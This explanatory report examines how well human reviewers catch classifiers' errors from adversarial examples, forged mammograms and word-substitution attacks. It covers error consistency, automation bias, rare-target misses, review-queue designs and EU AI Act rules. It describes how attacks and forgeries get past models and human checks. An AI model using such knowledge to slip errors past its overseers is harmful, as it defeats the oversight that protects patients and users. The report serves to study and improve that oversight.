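False alarms make an automated check less useful when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers have altered 1,000 of a million pictures, and a check flags 43% of the altered pictures and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 50,000 pictures, only 430 of them altered, and miss the other 570 altered pictures.

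Programs can also help find errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite. A pair might be "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If both models label both claims as true, they share an error, and a program can detect it without knowing which claim is correct. If both label only the false claim as true, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent.

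To find more of these errors, the researchers trained a program to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, between 31% and 48% of the claims in the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The ranking was much less accurate on kinds of claims that were not in the program's training data. Where it works, it can direct people to accepted claims that would not otherwise be flagged.

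## When a person can see that the machine is wrong

A second network misses an error when it makes the same mistake as the first. Hardly anyone looking at the altered panda would call it a gibbon, and this is the main argument for having people review what classifiers do. The argument depends on three premises:

1. The perturbation doesn't change the label the person would give.
2. The person sees both the input and the machine's output.
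3. The person knows the right answer without the machine.

All of them hold for the panda, but any one of them can fail on its own.

### A mismatch is enough

A reviewer can catch a machine's error without noticing the perturbation that caused it. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) explain in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a radiologist may be unable to see the faint noise added to a medical scan, but may easily catch the wrong diagnosis it causes, because that diagnosis doesn't fit what the scan still plainly shows.

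A reviewer needs both the picture and the label to see the mismatch. The label "gibbon, 99.3%" alone gives no reason for doubt, and the photograph alone looks like an ordinary panda. Tests of whether people can spot perturbations usually show them only the picture. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, for example, reports that people failed to mark 58% of altered pictures at a perturbation budget of 16, and counts those pictures as passing the human check. This fairly describes someone who screens pictures before a model receives them, but it is little evidence about someone who reviews the labels afterwards.

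*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also tested whether people notice perturbations, and found they did badly at small budgets and much better at a budget of 8 out of 255. It concludes that the smallest perturbations are the most dangerous, especially where human operators could otherwise spot something odd. Visible noise helps an operator work out why a model failed, but the operator can reject the label "gibbon" without knowing why the model produced it.

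A reviewer who judges the picture independently misses the machine's error only if both give the same wrong label. Two independent mistakes about the same picture will seldom match when there are 1,000 possible labels, but they always match when there are only two, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) found that models also failed most of the questions that people got wrong, but people and models rarely gave the same wrong answer. In most of these cases, a reviewer would have noticed the disagreement without knowing the right answer.

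### Seeing the picture properly

People's answers also depend on how they see the picture. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions about pictures from ten standard tests and reduced each to two possible answers. A hundred people answered them online under four conditions:

| How long the picture stayed on screen | Question only after the picture | Question also before the picture |
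|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% correct | 68.7% correct |
| As long as the person wanted | 75.8% correct | 81.0% correct |

Knowing the question in advance helped people by 5.2 percentage points when they could take their time, but by only 1.8 points when they got just a glimpse. A machine's label may similarly help a reviewer know what to look for, although the experiment didn't test this.

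Even with unlimited time and the question in advance, people scored only 60.6% on questions from V*, a test about small details in large pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The published human score on the full test is 98.95%. The questions and answer format differed, but the display probably contributed to the gap too. Kang and colleagues showed the pictures at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants couldn't zoom in. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, while at most two of five people did in any condition. A reviewer who sees a shrunken copy of the picture may therefore wrongly overrule a model that received more detail.

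### How often people share a network's mistakes

People can correct a machine only if they are right in the cases it gets wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how far the errors of people and networks overlap. If two observers have accuracies of p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the pictures:

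expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency (κ) adjusts for this expected agreement as Goel and colleagues' similarity score for language models does, but it is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the fraction of pictures on which one copies the other's result, right or wrong, while responding independently on the rest. If a network and its reviewer are each wrong on 20% of pictures, then among the pictures the network gets wrong, the reviewer also gets a fraction κ + (1 − κ) × 0.20 wrong and the rest right.

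Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images, which give one object the texture of another. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and sorted it into one of 16 categories. The last column below applies the 20% example to their results:

| Pair | κ on cue-conflict images | Errors of one that the other would get right |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 | 74% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 54% |
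| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 | 23% |

CORnet-S has feedback connections and a design modelled on the primate visual system, yet it made nearly the same errors as ResNet-50. On these pictures, a person would check a network's answers far better than another network of equal accuracy would. Consistency between people and networks was also close to zero on line drawings.

The exact values are uncertain. Klein and colleagues calculated that even 400 pictures leave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide. They also point out that κ can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. This lowers the scores of many pairs of people and networks, regardless of which pictures they find hard. When they reanalysed earlier results, the general difference between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between models did not.

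Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four strengths, collected 28,997 answers from 145 people, and ran five convolutional networks on the same pictures. They estimated that observers' underlying confidence in each label had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

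Steyvers and colleagues also combined the answers of each pair statistically. A person and a network together could beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, even when one partner was less accurate, but only if the gap in accuracy was fairly small. A much weaker partner contributes too few correct answers to make up for the errors it adds.

Some newer models make errors more like people's. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, averaged error consistency over 17 sets of distorted or simplified pictures. The average was 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large network. Blurring the pictures first raised the network's figure to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. On another set of distorted pictures, *LAION-C* (2025) found values from 0.15 to 0.45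 for a range of models.

Researchers who want a model of human vision welcome such increases, but the increases are a drawback for oversight, because people are less likely to catch errors they would make themselves. Steyvers and colleagues also note this conflict and recommend that machine advice be as independent of human judgement as possible.

Tests with brief viewing may not show how well a reviewer with more time would do. Wolff and colleagues expect that people who looked for longer would make fewer errors, and that a larger share of those errors would be random lapses. Kang and colleagues gave people unlimited time and showed them the question in advance. Of the 518 questions that people answered correctly under these conditions, only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of the eleven strongest models. Individual models missed as many as 353 of the 960 questions, so a reviewer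 would still have had many errors to correct in the weaker models. Each model also correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong.

All these figures describe accidental errors, which nobody designed for a particular model. Such errors tend to occur on unclear pictures, which people also find hard. An attacker can choose a picture that anyone would recognise, and then the reviewer's chance of missing the error is at most the chance of misreading that picture. Geirhos and colleagues report that people were about 96% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, although they again saw each one for only 200 milliseconds. Reviewers should therefore catch a larger share of the errors caused by faint noise than of a network's accidental errors, provided the noise leaves the content unchanged.

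### Forged mammograms

An attacker who isn't restricted to faint noise can change what the picture shows. Zhou and colleagues did this with mammograms. They trained a network to detect cancer using 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They also trained two image generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and one to remove it from those of breasts with cancer.

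The diagnostic network correctly classified 44 of 74 test images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. Removing the cancerous tissue from the images changed the diagnosis in 42 of those 44 cases, and inserting it changed the diagnosis in 209 of the 319. In total, the diagnosis changed in 251 of 363 cases, or 69.1%.

Five radiologists who specialise in breast imaging then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and said whether each was real. Afterwards they studied 100 real images side by side with their altered versions and a picture of the difference, and then judged 440 new ones. The table shows how often they were right:

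| Radiologist's experience | Fakes identified, before training | Real images accepted, before training | Fakes identified, after training | Real images accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the fakes, but the usual summary omits how often they rejected real images. The reader with 13 years' experience identified 51% of the fakes but also rejected 35% of the real images. After training, both rates rose equally for this reader, which suggests that the reader had become more willing to call an image fake, not better at telling fakes from real images. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The two readers who spent much more time than the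 others had the lowest overall accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues asked the readers only to judge whether the images were real, not to diagnose them, so the experiment did not test whether a radiologist would notice a wrong diagnosis. If a convincing tumour appears in the image and the network reports cancer, the report matches the image and a radiologist has no mismatch to notice. The network separated the altered images by their apparent diagnosis better than it separated real images by their true one. It scored 0.94 on the altered images and 0.82 on the real ones, on a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In that sense, the network mostly classified the altered images correctly, and the error was in the images it was given.

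The study shows that experts can't reliably detect forged tissue by eye, but it isn't evidence that they can't overrule a diagnosis caused by faint noise. To catch a forgery, a hospital would need information from outside the image. Zhou and colleagues write that earlier scans and clinical notes can alert a radiologist when someone has replaced an image entirely. These might also reveal that someone has added or removed a tumour. Secure storage that records every change to a file would also help, because it doesn't depend on anyone seeing the forgery.

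### Altered words

Some changes to text are invisible, such as swapping a letter for an identical-looking one from another alphabet. An attacker who replaces a whole word, however, puts a different word in front of the reader. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine attacks that replace words. The targets were models that classify short film and business reviews as positive or negative. The researchers showed 378 people a mixture of original and altered reviews of up to 50 words, asked whether each was positive or negative, and asked whether a computer had altered it. The table gives the overall results and those for six of the attacks:

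| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine together | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

With IGA, TextFooler and FGA, readers understood the altered reviews about as well as the originals, so a person who also saw the model's wrong label would usually object. With BAE and CLARE, readers' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Those attacks often changed the review's meaning or made it unclear, in which case the model's new label may not be wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues count such cases as failures of the attack, because someone trying to get fake news or hateful messages past a filter still needs readers to understand them.

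Suspicion alone would be a poor way to find altered texts. If 100 of 10,000 reviews were altered, readers would, at the average rates, suspect about 60 of them and about 2,120 of the others, so fewer than 3% of their suspicions would be correct. Readers were also imprecise about what had changed. In the altered reviews they suspected, they picked out 45% of the replaced words, or 52% in a separate task in which they were told how many to look for. Unclear meaning was a strong cue. People suspected 87% of the altered reviews they rated "not clear" and 26% of those they rated "very clear".

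These results come from 2023 and one simple task. The attacks didn't use today's language models, which could probably produce more natural replacements. Such replacements would be harder to suspect, but if they kept the meaning the same, a wrong label would also be easier to recognise.

### Are stronger models fooled by more visible changes?

If fooling a better model took larger changes, people might notice attacks more often as models improved. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured the changes needed to fool 283 ImageNet networks. For each of 1,000 pictures, they searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 length, that changed a network's label. Fooling more accurate networks generally took larger perturbations (the rank correlation between accuracy and perturbation size was 0.70).

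They then compared each perturbation with a map of the parts that people consider important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Here the trend went the other way, with perturbations falling less on these parts in more accurate networks (a correlation of −0.53). The average match between perturbation and map was 0.38 for a network with 79% accuracy. For the most accurate network, at nearly 90%, it was −0.15, so the changes fell slightly more on the parts that people consider unimportant.

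Linsley and colleagues regard this as a problem, because people may dismiss noise in the background as a harmless flaw. They would prefer attacks to need large changes to the important parts of a picture, because people would notice these more easily and would also find the object harder to recognise. They got closer to this by training networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. A successful attack on one of these networks might distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

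Distorting the monkey's face could be worse, however, for a reviewer who sees the label. Background noise leaves the face intact, so the reviewer can still see that "race car" is wrong. A distorted face might leave the reviewer unsure what the animal is, and so less ready to overrule the machine. Making an attack easier to notice can therefore make people's own judgement less reliable.

The evidence that stronger models need more visible changes is also limited. Linsley and colleagues inferred visibility from the size of the change and didn't test it on people. Their search took only three steps per attempt, so it may have missed smaller perturbations. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, came later and are more capable, but *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* describes attacks on them that people overlook more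 often than not.

Obvious changes can fool strong models too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models on photographs of ten easily recognised kinds of object, with geometric patterns laid over them. With the most opaque pattern, even the best models mislabelled about 13% of the pictures that people got right, and a reviewer would see both the pattern and the mistake.

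### Which answers people can judge unaided

Being independent of a machine doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell what the right answer is. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a factual answer is correct, a model is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. They compared the most common answer among three unaided people with the answers of two language models, Sonnet and Gemini. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and the models and 0.60 for the two models, so people were again the more independent checkers.

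But unaided people were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and on even fewer (20.6%) when they saw candidate answers from Sonnet. Across all items, unaided people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% and wrong where it was right on 15.5%. Always taking the person's answer over Sonnet's would therefore have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, but the methods that Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two did slightly worse on average than the better one alone. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for both models and people, so these figures shouldn't be read as typical of all oversight.

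The tasks differ too much in difficulty and number of possible answers for a strict ranking, but the range is wide:

| What people judged without a machine's help | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects in ordinary photographs | about 96% correct | Geirhos and colleagues |
| Detailed plans for unsafe actions | 89.7% recognised as unsafe | Shi and colleagues |
| Whether an unaltered review is positive | 88.8% correct | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
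| Mixed safety-related questions | 62.5% correct | Shi and colleagues |
| Small details in large pictures | 60.6% correct, with two options | Kang and colleagues |
| Whether a mammogram is forged | 29% to 71% of fakes identified | Zhou and colleagues |

In the tasks near the top, the reviewer can see the evidence and needs little special knowledge to judge it. Further down, the reviewer lacks knowledge of the subject, a sharp enough view of the picture, or a record of the picture before someone changed it. The same kind of picture can belong at either end, depending on how close the wrong label is to the right one.

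Forecasting is harder still, because nobody can check the answer until the event has happened. A reviewer can only compare the machine's forecast with their own, and both may rest on the same information. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of people and language models were positively correlated, strongly so on a question set called ForecastBench. The researchers then prompted the models to correct for human errors, to argue against the human view or to use different information. The errors stayed positively correlated in all cases but one.

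## How attention, deference and workload limit human review

Someone who can see that a panda is not a gibbon will correct the label only if the picture reaches them, they look at it properly, and they trust their own eyes over the machine. The number of altered pictures that reviewers catch is therefore

caught = altered pictures × share that reaches a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer catches

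Tests of people's unaided judgement don't measure how many of a classifier's errors reach a reviewer at work, or how many of those the reviewer catches. The share that reaches a reviewer depends on staffing and on how the operator picks cases for review. Deference to the machine and fading attention reduce the share that reviewers catch.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence, including one's own judgement, contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag.

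Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image was a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. For 12 of the other 40, the suggestion was wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category:

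| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody had altered these mammograms, unlike the forged ones that Zhou and colleagues showed to radiologists, so the images still contained the evidence against a wrong suggestion. Very experienced readers still got more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion wrong. However, a wrong BI-RADS category is more plausible than the label "gibbon" on a picture of a panda, because the boundaries between neighbouring categories are not sharp.

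The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, so harder images might explain part of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated, which makes it risky to apply the figures directly to practice. The simulated system was wrong on 30% of the main set, so readers had many chances to become suspicious of it. They might defer even more to a system that is nearly always right.

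*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared nine readers' judgments of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, which avoids the problem of different images. The readers were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the same scans without AI. The rate for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, while the rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't establish that long experience protects readers completely.

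Reviewers also defer more when a correction takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if this required extra work or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A review screen that accepts a label with one click but needs five to change it will probably let more errors through. Deference also varies between groups of people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% among the US public and 3.9% among cadets at the West Point military academy. Both rates are far below those for the mammograms, so no single figure for automation bias applies to every task.

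### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial baggage scans. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), the share of targets the volunteers missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

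Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, by a researcher in the field, describes a test of the same effect in a Boston hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work, one or two a week. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When a group of radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

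Attacks on a classifier could be very rare. The closest evidence on how well people spot very rare targets comes from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for 78 prohibited items in simulated X-rays of luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of about 200 million searches. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had little at stake, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

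Mind wandering seems to cause much of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People were less accurate when their minds wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the effect. The researchers relied on people's own reports and didn't control when their minds wandered, so the causal claim is less certain than the title implies.

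A visible failure may restore attention, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect with no outward sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small. People who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the results of earlier rounds didn't correct this.

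These experiments may exaggerate the problem for someone checking labels. A knife can be hidden in a cluttered bag, while the panda fills most of the photograph. The reviewer is also looking for wrong labels rather than altered pictures, so if the classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary pictures, wrong labels come up often enough to keep them alert even when attacks are extremely rare. But Mitroff found that players adjusted to how often each item appeared, so a reviewer used to correcting dog breeds might still overlook a kind of error that hardly ever occurs.

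### Does adding a person improve the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary:

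| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with tasks that used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI. When sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

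People are far more accurate than the network on pictures with faint adversarial noise, so these results favour a human reviewer. But the reviewer doesn't know which pictures an attacker has altered, and the network may be more accurate on ordinary ones. Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so a reviewer who slightly lowers it could still be worth employing if they catch the dangerous errors.

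The results varied greatly between experiments, few of which gave people much chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the average g against the better partner was −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.3, but the credible interval (−0.18 to +0.48) includes zero. No experiment varied the feedback directly, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Reviewers at work often get no feedback because nobody finds out which labels were wrong.

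### A million pictures a day

Suppose a classifier labels a million pictures a day, and attackers have altered 200 of them enough to change the label but not what people see. Reviewers spend five seconds on each picture and catch 70% of the altered ones they are shown. If they check a random 1%, they see 10,000 pictures, about two of them altered, and catch 1.4 on average.

The operator could instead add a second model and send people only the pictures on which the two models disagree. Suppose the second model gives a different label for 40 of the 200 altered pictures and makes the same mistake as the classifier on the other 160. Reviewers then catch 28. The second model also disagrees about some unaltered pictures, and this determines the cost:

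| What people review | Pictures | Altered pictures among them | Caught | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Disagreements, including 1% of unaltered pictures | 10,038 | 40 | 28 | 14 |
| Disagreements, including 5% of unaltered pictures | 50,030 | 40 | 28 | 69 |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 200 | 140 | 1,389 |

Reviewing pictures on which the classifier and a second model disagree catches 20 times as many altered pictures for the same 14 hours of work. If the second model disagrees with the classifier on 5% of unaltered pictures, the work grows fivefold and people catch no more attacks, though they may correct more of the classifier's accidental errors.

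Even perfect reviewers would catch only 40 of the 200 altered pictures each day, because the other 160 never reach them. Raising the reviewers' success rate from 70% to 100% would catch 12 more pictures a day. Keeping the rate at 70% but using a second model that disagreed on 80 altered pictures instead of 40 would catch 28 more.

Reviewing false alarms takes time and can also add errors, because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly overruled the classifier on 2% of the 9,998 unaltered pictures in the second row, they would add about 200 errors a day while removing 28. The operator might accept this if the errors caused by attackers were much more harmful. The 70% detection rate is also optimistic if attention fades. Only one picture in 250 in that queue is altered, and if reviewers detected these at the 27% rate for the rarest items in *Airport Scanner*, they would catch 11 instead of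 28.

### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

Reviewers who name the object before seeing the classifier's label can't defer to it, and a program can then compare the two answers. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. They may still defer once they see it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their first judgement, or that they had another or unclear reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

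An operator can prevent this by keeping the reviewer's first answer and sending any conflict to another person. But naming a picture takes longer than approving a label, and the program needs a rule for answers such as "bear" when the label is "giant panda". The reviewer also loses any help the label might have given about where to look.

The evidence for routing selected cases to people comes from selecting them by low model confidence, not by disagreement between models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people the 122 test questions on which an AI model was least confident. The model was wrong on 76 of them (62%), so the routing did bring its errors to people. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was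 wrong and human review was most needed. Low confidence is also a poor way to select attacked pictures for review, since attacks tend to raise the model's confidence.

Seeded test cases are pictures with known errors that an operator mixes into the normal work. Many countries require something similar at airports, where software projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they find one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether adding such cases makes people better at finding real targets (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). Their participants looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, and showing people where it was after they answered, helped them find more of the Ts in the original 250 with hardly any extra false alarms. In a version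 with two possible targets and 32 participants, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The benefit of adding test cases didn't extend to other kinds of target. When people looked for both T and O but the test cases contained only one of these letters, they got no better at finding the other. Training on known attacks may therefore not help a reviewer catch new kinds. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

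Becker and colleagues added one test case for every five real displays. At that rate, a queue of 10,000 pictures a day would need 2,000 test cases. Far fewer would still be useful for measurement, because without them an operator can't tell whether reviewers catch 70% of errors or 30%. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100 test cases, their true rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 60% and 80%.

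A second reader helps to the extent that the two readers miss different pictures. If each misses 30% of the altered pictures independently, both miss 9%, and together they catch about 36 of the 40 in the example. Gorbett and colleagues' formula for shared error also applies to people. If the readers' misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 15%, and together they catch 34. In these two cases, adding a second reader doubles the work and catches six to eight more altered pictures than one reader would alone.

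Experiments disagree about how random people's misses are. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite work in which people searched the same display twice for a T among Ls, and missing it once hardly changed their chance of missing it again. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that, in other displays, people missed the same target twice 12.8% of the time, when chance predicted 6.8%. Both experiments tested one person looking twice. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on two people as mixed, because a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect in one experiment but not in another. Reviewers also have to work separately, since someone who knows that a colleague has approved a label may defer to them.

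### Ben Green's objection

Many laws and policies let public bodies use algorithms as long as a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they do harm. They assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, which the evidence mostly contradicts. The promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise be hard to justify. When the algorithm fails, the blame falls on the person who approved its output instead of on the agency that chose it or the company that built it.

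Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it.

The million-picture example shows how such a rule can mislead. The operator could truthfully announce that people review every disagreement between two models, even though 172 of the 200 altered pictures kept their wrong labels. But Green was writing about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where a person may be no more accurate than the algorithm. People nearly always know what an ordinary photograph shows, so the objection about ability is weaker for these pictures. The objection about false reassurance still applies in full.

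Researchers who have recently proposed frameworks for oversight accept much of this criticism. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They define oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and say that organisations must assign and train people for it. They also divide oversight into layers, in which one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns across many outputs and change the system, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. A reviewer who rejects one "gibbon" label corrects only that picture, but a developer who sees a hundred similar corrections may discover the attack.

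*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary and sufficient for an effective overseer. The person must have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can remove) and the motivation to do the job properly. Reviewers in the example lack the knowledge to recognise a risk in the 160 altered pictures they never see.

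In four workshops, Faas and colleagues also watched specialists in psychology or computer science try to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight first as a problem of organisation and then as one of interface design.

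These frameworks set out what overseers need, but they don't show that organisations that follow them catch more errors. They address Green's criticism only if operators also measure how many errors their reviewers catch and are prepared to withdraw a system if that number is too low.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias and adversarial examples in its rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

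Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

Neither article sets a minimum for robust accuracy or for the share of errors that overseers must catch. Making people aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy if it only means putting a warning in the manual. Radiologists know that cancers are rare and important, yet they missed more of them in routine work. The rule on biometric matches requires two people to check each match separately, which is closer to the arrangements researchers have tested.

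Neither article applies yet. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A service that only labels holiday photographs falls outside both articles.
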